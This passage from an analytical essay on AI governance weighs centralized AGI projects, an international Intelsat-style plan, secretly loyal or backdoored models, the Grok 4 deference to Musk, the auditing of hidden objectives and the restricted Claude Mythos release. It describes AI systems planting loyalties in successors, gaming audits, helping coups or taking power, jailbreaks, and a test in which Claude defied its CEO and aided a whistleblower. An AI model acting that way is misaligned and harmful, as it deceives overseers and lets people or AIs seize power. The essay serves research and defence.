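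Several labs may be better at discovering that AI systems scheme, while a single project may be better able to act on the discovery. If so, the best time to reduce the number of projects would be after finding clear evidence of scheming but before the systems became too capable to control, though that moment is hard to recognize.

Readers also disagreed about whether delay would be a drawback. One expected centralization to slow AI down massively, as they thought had happened in fusion research when governments put most of their money into one reactor design. Others thought fusion had simply been waiting for better materials. The note listed bureaucracy as a drawback because it might shrink the American lead. But a slow project could be an advantage to someone who thinks alignment needs more time. One author accepted that this was reasonable but said they would rather not slow things down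 through incompetence.

The claim that centralizing would do little about takeover is fairly strong for an American project meant to beat China. It is much weaker for a project that includes China, which the note was not about. In the comments, an author said that the case for merging the American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for merging American ones, because Washington can regulate its own companies but not China's. The author also thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree.

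A few of these views do not fit the expected pattern. Fear of an AI takeover leads people to support centralization only if the central project is likely to be careful. One commenter, who worked on alignment and feared that badly managed AI would kill everyone, thought an American government project was a bad idea for the near future. They had stopped weighing its benefits because they expected the Trump administration to appoint someone to lead it who would not understand the danger or care about it.

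### Limiting what a central project can do

A proposal in the discussion of Forethought's note would limit a single central project to pre-training a model and testing it for catastrophic risks. Pre-training is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. More than five private companies would adapt the tested model for particular uses and sell it. The central project could not sell services, lobby or do anything else with its AI, so it could not charge monopoly prices or use superhuman political advice to influence elections. Since nobody else in the West could do pre-training, there would be no Western race to build stronger base models.

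This separates the power to build AI from the power to sell it, but the project would still have its models before anyone else. It would also be allowed to turn them into agents that do AI research, which may be their most valuable use. Its directors could favor one company over another, or a president could order them to ignore the restrictions. According to the proposal itself, it is unclear whether such limits would hold.

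The April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, advises governments to "coup-proof" any central project they decide they need. More generally, it recommends clear rules on what governments may use AI for, and AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

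Some of this advice is hard to follow once there is only one project. An army could still buy from several suppliers, but they would all adapt the same base model. If somebody at the central project had hidden a loyalty in that model, every supplier's version might inherit it, and no independent developer would have comparable expertise to find it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends more checks inside the project. Special auditors would examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage of development. Another group would prepare for crises, including stolen weights, a threat of military action and an attempt by insiders to seize power. These measures would probably help against a disloyal employee, but they would help less against the project's director or the president, who might be able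 to dismiss the auditors.

In 2023, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio proposed that democracies set up a network of publicly funded, nonprofit laboratories. They would work together on safe AI and on defenses against dangerous systems, and would keep hazardous results secret. If one laboratory lost control of its AI, or a government tried to use it to seize power, the others could respond with systems of similar strength. According to one commenter on Forethought's note, the laboratories could train their systems at the same time on their own computers, so that none would get far ahead.

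Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs as an alternative to MAGIC's single site. They think it might produce a wider range of ideas but would be harder to secure and control. Bengio takes the danger of AI takeover very seriously, but he wants several labs because he also worries about who would control a single one. His plan protects less against repeated gambles, since any of the labs could make a fatal mistake. That may be acceptable if the labs share their safety research and agree to pause together.

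### An international project modeled on Intelsat

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a later Forethought paper, considers whether several governments could share a monopoly. It argues that the usual comparisons, with the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, are misleading because people will use AGI mainly for commerce. Intelsat was an international organization that built the first global communications satellite network. Governments founded it in 1964 under a temporary agreement that gave the United States the largest share, and later negotiated a permanent agreement.

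The philosopher William MacAskill turned this into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project and would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. Countries that did not join but agreed not to compete would get a share of the profits and access to some of the AI. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

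The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders. MacAskill gives the United States this much power because he doubts it would join otherwise.

Without the requirement for the founders' consent, the United States could end up able to make even major decisions alone. It would own 52 percent of the project and the other eight founders 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be set aside for countries in good standing, and governments and private investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Private investors would have no vote. If they bought all 23 percent and the treaty counted only the other shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent, which is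 just over two-thirds. But the draft treaty, which also appears in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and leaves out the founders' separate consent.

MacAskill also wants physical protection in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the data centers would be in other countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut the data centers down. The project would encrypt the weights so that at least six founders had to cooperate to unlock them. Shamir's secret sharing can do this by hiding the key in a polynomial of degree five and giving each founder one point on its curve. Any six points are enough to recover the key, but five give no information about it.

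This protects the weights while they are in storage. However, the project has to decrypt them to run the model, and half of the computers would be on American soil. The shutdown switches are meant to address this, but MacAskill thinks the United States might not accept them. He suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and have the power to destroy only those. In a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, a reader raised the opposite problem, that the technology would be very hard to contain once several countries were involved, and thought this alone might make the plan undesirable.

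Fear of concentrated power is one of the main reasons for the plan. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AI began improving itself so fast that the first AGI project gained an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. The project would have decided whom its AI obeys, so it could become a world government even if no one had planned it. If a single company or country ran the project, its chief executive or president might become a dictator. If several democracies ran it together, they would be more likely to resist a leader who tried to take control, because each would fear losing its own independence.

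On this reasoning, someone who worries about dictatorship could prefer a single project to competing companies, which is the reverse of the usual prediction. This depends on the alternative. An international project spreads power compared with a project run only by the United States, but concentrates it compared with several well-regulated companies. MacAskill acknowledges the second comparison and lists the concentration of power among his main hesitations.

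Some people who fear a takeover would dislike other parts of the plan. To get far ahead of any competitor, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for the ability to slow down at the most dangerous stage. That is worthwhile only if the governments do slow down at that stage.

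MacAskill has since become less sure that an international project is desirable. In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version, he says he now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have a limited effect, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either outcome would weaken the case for giving anyone a monopoly.

### Vitalik Buterin's polls

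In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, polled Twitter users on whether they would trust anyone with a monopoly on advanced AI. Each of his nine polls asked whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone or let a particular group, such as a company, government or international body, have it ten years before everyone else. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin reported that in each poll, most respondents chose the delay.

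These results are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The polls were small, and anyone who saw them could answer. Many respondents were probably Buterin's followers from cryptocurrency, a field that attracts people who distrust central control. The polls also gave no option to let several companies keep competing, so they don't show that respondents preferred open weights or a free market to a monopoly.

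The polls also don't distinguish between the two fears, because a person who expects an AI takeover has just as much reason to choose a delay as someone who expects a dictatorship. The delay option also left out enforcement. Somebody would have to stop every company and government from building advanced AI for ten years, and would need considerable power to do so. Still, the respondents rejected every group Buterin offered, including the international ones, so for this audience at least, putting several countries in charge was not enough to make a monopoly acceptable.

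## AI models with secret loyalties

The voting rules and shutdown switches in MacAskill's plan for an international project would do little good if the project's AI secretly worked for one member. A private company's model could have the same flaw. Hidden loyalties are a hard test of the argument, often made by people who favor open weights, that outsiders must be able to look inside a model before they can trust it.

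*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the people who run, audit or use it. A model whose published rules require it to favor its maker is therefore loyal, but not secretly. The paper calls the actor the principal, who might be a hostile government, an executive at an AI company or someone else with power. The loyalty is also deliberate, as Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* states explicitly when summarizing the definition. Kwon and colleagues think governments, customers and the public may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones call for technical defenses.

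### Narrow and broad loyalties

Secret loyalties differ in how widely they are active and how freely the model chooses its actions. A loyalty may activate only in response to one particular signal, or the model may examine every situation for a chance to help its principal. When it acts, it may do one fixed thing or use its own judgment. The table shows the four combinations of these extremes for an imaginary travel assistant that secretly works for a hotel chain.

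| | Does one fixed thing | Decides for itself what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Active in one situation** | When a customer asks for a hotel in Lisbon, it puts the chain's hotel first. | When a customer works for a rival chain, it does whatever it thinks will hurt the rival, such as booking an inconvenient flight. |
| **Active all the time** | In any conversation, it looks for a chance to mention the chain's summer offer. | In any conversation, it looks for ways to help the chain, perhaps by talking a guest out of a complaint or steering a journalist away from a story. |

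An assistant that secretly favors one Lisbon hotel is little worse than a misleading advertisement. A coup would probably need something closer to a spy, a model that is always active and makes its own decisions, because nobody can write instructions in advance for every obstacle. Researchers have built narrow loyalties for testing, but whether current methods could produce a broad one is still unknown.

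*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks hidden manipulation by sophistication. Banerjee and Aarne worry least about a general political bias, since ordinary testing would probably reveal it. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a particular signal, are already feasible. They judged that current models were not yet aware or independent enough to scheme on somebody's behalf without such a signal, but might become so in the near future.

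### From an AI company to an army

Forethought's 2025 report on coups describes how a secret loyalty could spread from an AI company to an army. Suppose the company has replaced most of its researchers with AI systems that obey the chief executive. If the executive orders them to make the next model secretly loyal, ordinary obedience is enough for them to comply. That model helps build its successors and passes the loyalty on, and eventually the army adopts systems that these models designed. The army would test the systems before buying them, but the company's internal models might already have worked hard to make sure they passed. Once the systems were in use, the executive could order a coup at any time.

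At present, an executive who wanted to give a prominent AI model a secret loyalty would need human accomplices. Forethought judged in 2025 that this took so much technical work that somebody would probably notice. Automating the work could remove the people who would notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's model Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into the company's products, although Anthropic says this has not yet made its research twice as fast. Even if a company automates most of its coding, many people there can still know what it is training and why.

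Forethought describes a fictional scenario set in 2030, in which Nathan Reeves runs a centralized US government project. Reeves replaces the researchers with obedient AI systems, then begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser suggests making all future systems loyal to Reeves personally. Later, when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. His initial motive is to keep dangerous technology away from people he distrusts, which may be more realistic than a plain wish to be dictator.

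A coup plotter would not need every military robot to be loyal. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to be on the winning side and avoid bloodshed, so plotters succeed by persuading everyone that they have already won, which is why they seize radio stations and announce their victory. Davidson concludes that secret loyalty in 10 percent of an army's AI systems could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Telling military AI to stay out of politics when in doubt could therefore help a disloyal minority win.

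### A danger that alignment does not remove

A secretly loyal model is an alignment success for its principal, because it reliably pursues the goals the principal gave it. The threat therefore worries even people who expect companies to solve alignment.

If alignment turns out to be very hard, coup plotters can't be sure their AI is loyal to them, but they might try anyway. Forethought describes a scenario in which a coup succeeds at first, but the AI systems that carried it out turn out to be misaligned and take power for themselves.

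A secret loyalty has a human beneficiary, whereas misalignment benefits no one because nobody chose the AI's goals. Kwon and colleagues think this difference helps defenders. Only a limited number of people, companies and governments could plausibly be the beneficiary, so an auditor can check how a model treats each of them instead of searching for every conceivable goal. The threat of dismissal or prison might also deter people from planting a secret loyalty.

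The person a model is secretly loyal to may be running the company that develops it. Unlike a training process that accidentally produces a misaligned model, an executive can keep auditors out, find out which tests they use and prepare for them.

Work on secret loyalties has brought together researchers with different priorities. Kwon's co-authors include Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who are known mainly for their work on AI takeover, and Davidson, who studies coups. Another is Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI was among those Jeremy Howard attacked. They can all want better ways to detect a model's real goals without agreeing on which danger comes first.

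### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes reproducing the behavior on the first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

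Howard got a similar result, and also asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York. According to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, Grok studied the polls and then looked at Musk's posts, which did not mention the election. Grok then noted that the Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage could conflict with "Elon's vision".

Grok did not always search for Musk's views. When another user asked the same question about Israel and Palestine, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of the arguments on each side. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that Grok did not search for Musk's views on the best type of mango.

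Grok readily repeated its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The prompt called for sources representing all sides of a controversy and did not mention Musk, which counted against the simplest explanation, that xAI had told Grok to follow him. Willison's best guess was that Grok knew xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, and therefore looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in the Arizona Daily Star, suggested that Grok interpreted the question as being about what xAI supports.

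On July 15, xAI gave much the same account. It said Grok had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, and had then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI described this as a problem and added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. Two days earlier, xAI had said it was also working on a fix to the model.

If xAI's account is right, Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty, because nobody intended the behavior. Grok also made its searches in full view of the user, which a model competently hiding a loyalty would not do. Kwon and colleagues mention the incident as a sign that the threat is not purely theoretical. That seems fair, but the incident is evidence about how a model can come to favor someone, and provides little evidence about whether anyone is trying to cause this.

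Outsiders also had no way to confirm xAI's explanation. The company had not published a system card, the document in which developers usually describe how they trained and tested a model. A model could have picked up the same habit because someone at xAI rewarded it for agreeing with the owner. As long as innocent explanations are this plausible, someone who planted a loyalty on purpose could offer one too.

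A cruder case had come to light in February, when users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Fortune, 2025). Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it as soon as people complained. He thought this showed the system was working, since xAI had left its prompts open for users to read.

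He was right that openness had exposed the change. But one employee had been able to change, without approval, what a widely used product would tell people about its owner. Users also made both discoveries without the weights, which xAI had kept private. They only had to read Grok's instructions and watch its searches, but those might show no trace of a loyalty inside the weights.

### What auditors need to see

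According to Kwon and colleagues, researchers have already given open-weight test models secret loyalties that conversation-only audits failed to detect. Deeper access can help. The best-known evidence comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to identify it.

The model's objective was to get high scores from the automated grader used in training, rather than to be loyal to a person, and it pursued this even when it made its answers worse for the user. For example, it added chocolate to unsuitable dishes because it believed that graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

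The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. They studied the model's behavior, used tools that pick out the concepts active inside it, and searched the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

One unsuccessful team is not much evidence, since it may have been unlucky. Also, no team tried to find the objective with the weights but without the training data, which is the access the public gets from most open-weight releases. The result supports giving auditors more than conversation with the model, but it doesn't show whether publishing the weights would have been enough.

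### What open weights add

Published weights let anyone with suitable hardware study a model's internals without the developer's permission. This matters if the developer's own chief executive is suspected of giving the model a secret loyalty. The company could choose a friendly auditor or end an audit that was going badly, but it has no control over who examines published weights.

Publishing the weights also gives investigators more time. Davidson pointed out in the AXRP interview that somebody might invent a better test five years after a company had trained a secretly loyal model. If the weights still existed, the test could expose the plot, so a careful plotter would want to lock them away. The plotter couldn't do that once thousands of people had copies, so the irreversibility that Holly Elmore protested against in 2023 would help investigators in this case.

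A published model also stays the same after an audit, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it without telling anyone, as the February change to Grok's prompt illustrates on a small scale. Anyone with a file of weights can compute its fingerprint, a short code that would almost certainly change if someone altered the file. Forethought recommends that companies save fingerprints of their own models in several safe places and check them regularly. Outsiders can do the same with open weights.

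However, an open model can carry hidden behavior too. Banerjee and Aarne describe how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone outside the company, planted a backdoor around the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are public. The backdoor didn't make the model loyal to anyone, but it shows that a developer can publish a model without knowing everything in it.

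Even complete access to a model might not reveal a secret loyalty. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can backdoor certain simple neural networks in a way that no efficient test will detect, even if the tester has the whole network and its training data. The proof doesn't cover modern language models, so it doesn't rule out auditing them successfully, but it does mean that nobody can assume a model is safe merely because anyone can inspect it.

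Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect only that model, which is the biggest gap in openness as a safeguard against secret loyalties. In the coup scenario Forethought describes, the loyalty spreads through models the company uses internally, and then through military systems that no government would publish. A company could release a model with no secret loyalties every few months while its most capable model was secretly loyal to the chief executive.

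Auditors with deep access could fill some of these gaps. Forethought wants them to see a model's internals and training data, and ideally also the training code, the code that generated the data, and the full history of changes to that code. Planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques, which would be much easier to spot in these records than in the finished weights.

| Form of access | Who can look | Internals | Training data and code | Unreleased models |
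|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid service | Any customer | No | No | No |
| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Deep access for auditors | People the company or the law admits | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the terms include them |

Deep access is clearly better for finding a secret loyalty if the auditors are independent and someone makes the company admit them, but those conditions are hard to meet. California dropped compulsory outside audits from SB 53. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web. For companies that refuse outsiders deep access, Forethought suggests giving an internal team full access and outsiders less. That would help against a rogue engineer, but an internal team answers to the executives it may need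 to investigate.

Some secrecy would also help the auditors. Davidson notes that staff who know how another team will test a model can prepare the model for those tests, and recommends keeping the two teams' work separate. The same problem would arise if auditors published all their methods. The best way to detect a secret loyalty might therefore be to combine an open model with some secret tests, which would be hard to reconcile with openness as a general principle.

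### Controls on executives

Preventing anyone from planting a loyalty in the first place would be better. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between keeping a model's weights confidential and preserving its integrity, which means preventing secret or unauthorized changes. Governments and companies have paid more attention to confidentiality, but a developer that guards its weights perfectly against foreign spies may still do nothing to stop its own chief executive from planting a loyalty. Developers that publish their weights give up confidentiality but still have to protect the model's integrity during training.

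Forethought therefore wants security that binds even an AI company's most senior people. Several people would review all the code that goes into a model, and separate teams would control different stages of its development, even after AI could do all the work. The company would log how its staff used powerful models and require several people's permission to use a version without safeguards. A test team would try to defeat these protections by planting a secret loyalty in a model under realistic conditions. Forethought also wants AI systems to refuse to plant loyalties and to alert outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup.

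These controls would slow researchers down, and an executive could use that as an excuse to abolish them. Forethought replies that some of the controls would be written into contracts with governments, which neither side can change alone. It also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years dismantling safeguards first. This is a guess, though a reasonable one. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will develop the necessary defenses for commercial reasons alone. They want US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security, and the government to fund research on detecting tampered models.

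A company can adopt all of these controls whether or not it publishes its weights. They also protect against some forms of AI takeover, because a misaligned AI inside the company might try to tamper with its successors in the same way. People who want closed models because they fear misalignment and people who want open models because they fear a coup could therefore support them all.

### Buying from several suppliers

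Governments can also protect themselves by using models from several developers and having them check one another's work. A principal who has corrupted one company's model probably hasn't corrupted its rivals' models. Misalignment may be harder to catch this way, since different companies' models are more likely to share a misalignment than a secret loyalty.

Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of selling a secretly loyal model. The chance that at least one model is secretly loyal is about 14 percent, as in the earlier example of three AGI projects, but the chance that all three are is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Anyone who thinks a single bad model is fatal should therefore prefer one supplier, while anyone who thinks good models can restrain a bad one should prefer three.

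Davidson's point about passive armies complicates this, because the disloyal third may still win if the two honest suppliers' robots stay out of a political crisis. Having several suppliers therefore helps only if their systems monitor one another and are prepared to resist an illegal order, and it is hard to specify when a military robot should resist.

Having several suppliers gives little protection if they all depend on one developer's AI, which is also the problem with a single AGI project. This is a reason to want more than one frontier developer, but it does not require any of them to publish weights. For someone who mainly fears secret loyalties, the case for several developers and strong audits is more convincing than the case for open release.

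### Doubts about the threat

Davidson has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10 percent, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This is a personal judgment that covers all three routes to a coup, so his estimate for secret loyalties alone would presumably be lower.

Filan suggested in the AXRP interview that plotters would be deterred by the fear that the AI would betray them, because an AI that can hide its loyalty to the chief executive from everyone else may also be hiding its own goals from the chief executive. Davidson answered that the company would have better tests than outsiders do, including some that the AI had never learned to pass. He also expects people to be able to create secret loyalties before AI systems can scheme unaided, because a large research effort can accomplish more than one model working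 out its situation alone.

Filan still objected that even an executive who was 95 percent sure of the AI would be accepting a 1 in 20 chance of causing an AI takeover, and that people who run AI companies already have comfortable lives. Davidson replied that a company willing to release a model has already accepted some risk that it is misaligned, and that making it loyal to the boss may not add much to that risk. But he conceded that someone planning a coup would probably have to deploy the AI in the army faster than a cautious person would, so an executive who feared misalignment might hesitate. If so, persuading AI executives that AI takeover is a real danger could also make a coup less likely.

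Davidson has doubts of his own. A company planning a coup would have to worry that curious employees, records of the training data or tests not yet invented would expose it, and until quite late it might expect to be caught. An army would also have hundreds of different systems rather than identical robots running one company's model, and many would come from contractors who review designs and already look for Chinese sabotage. Davidson does not know whether an AI could keep secret control of something so complicated.

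He sees fewer technical obstacles to the overt loyalty that a president might demand of military AI. Nobody would need an audit to discover such loyalty, and publishing the weights would not prevent it. Someone who fears coups in general should therefore spend at least as much effort on the rules for government and military AI as on detecting hidden loyalties.

The AI staff might also refuse to take part. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on an experiment in which Anthropic was supposedly about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. When Claude raised the problem with the company's leaders, a simulated Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told it to stop. Claude continued to object and helped an employee blow the whistle.

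A model that overrules the head of its company is encouraging to people who fear a coup, because the plot in Forethought's report depends on AI staff who do as they are told, but it is a warning sign to people who fear an AI takeover. The lead researcher said the findings exposed serious gaps in control and accountability. The scenario is weak evidence of what Claude would do in a real company, because the researchers designed it to test Claude's willingness to follow instructions. An executive planning a coup would presumably look for a more obedient model.

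## The restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026

When Forethought warned about exclusive access in April 2025, the public could usually use a leading company's best model within months of its completion. But on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it offered the model to a group of organizations it had chosen, in a program called Project Glasswing.

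### Why Anthropic withheld the model

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers fixed all of these before Anthropic described them publicly.

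Anyone who finds a software flaw can repair it or use it to break in. Anthropic expected others to have similar models soon, and it wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers could use them. It gave Claude Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. It hoped to offer equally strong models to everyone eventually, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try those safeguards on a weaker model first.

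These reasons concern misuse and have little to do with AI takeover, although people who fear takeover had long wanted companies to hold back their strongest models.

Some readers suspected that the restricted release was marketing. They argued that cheaper models can also find ordinary flaws if someone pays for enough searching, and that a company slightly ahead of its rivals loses little by calling its product too dangerous to sell. This was reasonable, because OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 and later found no significant misuse. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June, which counts against the suspicion.

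That announcement added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It also gave some idea of how Anthropic chose them. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and thought hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would need the best defensive tools.

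### Three days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both used the same weights, but Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. If a request seemed to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It admitted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards.

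Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting around the safeguards on a wide range of tasks, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thought preventing such methods entirely was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive to find, and to catch people using them. For this purpose it began storing all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days.

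At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12, Anthropic received an order from the US government to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order was an export control, a rule that limits who may receive a technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users the order covered, so it shut off both models for all customers.

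The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, had told senior White House officials about a jailbreak that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. This account comes mostly from Anthropic, but its argument about standards is a good one, since nobody has built safeguards that never fail.

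The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations on June 26 (Constellation Research, *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). It lifted the export controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), so less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, officials were treating another company's model as a similar danger.

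Because the weights were closed, Anthropic could withdraw a widely used model within about a day. This will reassure people who fear a dangerous model, but those who fear concentrated power will notice that one letter, with no published evidence and no hearing, was enough to take the model away from everybody.

Asawa and Gonzalez also reasoned that if the government would not accept a model this strong with safeguards, it was unlikely to accept one whose safeguards anyone could remove. They concluded that campaigning for open weights at the frontier would accomplish little unless somebody also dealt with the safety problem.

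### The objection to one company choosing

Critics worried about coups granted that Anthropic had behaved responsibly, and many thought the delay was wise. They objected that a private company was deciding which infrastructure mattered and which organizations deserved to protect themselves, with no agreed rules and nobody to answer to. The next company to reach such a threshold might be less careful.

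Deciding which credible defenders get the model first is also partly a political choice. An American company will tend to think of the firms whose software Americans use, while people in a smaller country might consider their own government's cybersecurity agency a more important defender than an American bank. If Anthropic favored democracies, it would have to decide which governments counted and what to do about an ally whose leader was dismantling the courts. If it ignored such questions, it could unintentionally help one side in a struggle for power.

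People plotting a coup would also have good reason to pressure or infiltrate a company with this role, or to win over its executives, because whoever controlled access could arm one side and leave the other exposed.

The Stimson Center, a foreign policy institute in Washington, applied the objection to the government as well. It noted that the June order followed a public clash between Anthropic and the administration over military use of Claude, so people could reasonably suspect that officials were using a safety measure to discipline a company. It also warned that other countries might turn to Chinese models now that the US government had cut off their access to American AI without notice. The partial restoration of access on June 26 would not have reassured them, since it began with American organizations while Glasswing had members in many other countries.

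The Stimson Center wanted governments to put less effort into limiting access and more into resilience, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had urged in 2025. It cited Nathan Lambert, who researches open models and estimated that they trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. On that estimate, anyone would be able to download a model like Mythos within a year. Meanwhile, the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from hackers.

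This is a strong argument against relying on restriction for long, but a weaker one against Glasswing, which used the delay to repair software. Anthropic had said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws, rather than finding them, now held defenders back. The Stimson Center conceded that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind. But it feared the precedent, because a less scrupulous company could later use the same reasoning to decide who gets AI and what answers they receive.

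### How coup risk and proliferation risk trade off

In their 2025 Forethought report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compared how the risk of a coup and the risk of proliferation change with the number of people who hold a dangerous capability. Proliferation means that the capability spreads to terrorists, foreign adversaries or other hostile actors. The table applies the report's reasoning to a model that is very good at hacking.

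| Who can use the capability | Coup risk | Proliferation risk | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Low, if nobody can get around the guardrails | Low, if nobody steals the weights | None, since Anthropic's staff could use Mythos |
| One actor | Very high | Low, if nobody steals the weights | Mythos before Anthropic's partners received it |
| Several trusted actors | Lower, because they can check one another | Somewhat higher, because any of them could misuse it | Project Glasswing |
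| Everyone | Lowest, because nobody has exclusive access | Highest | An open-weight model as strong as Mythos |

Withholding a capability from everyone looks safest on both counts, provided that even a chief executive cannot bypass the guardrails. An executive who could bypass them would have a capability that nobody else has. Forethought therefore strongly recommends against letting a single actor hold a dangerous capability, and prefers that several trusted parties share it under supervision. It thinks most AI capabilities are harmless enough to make public.

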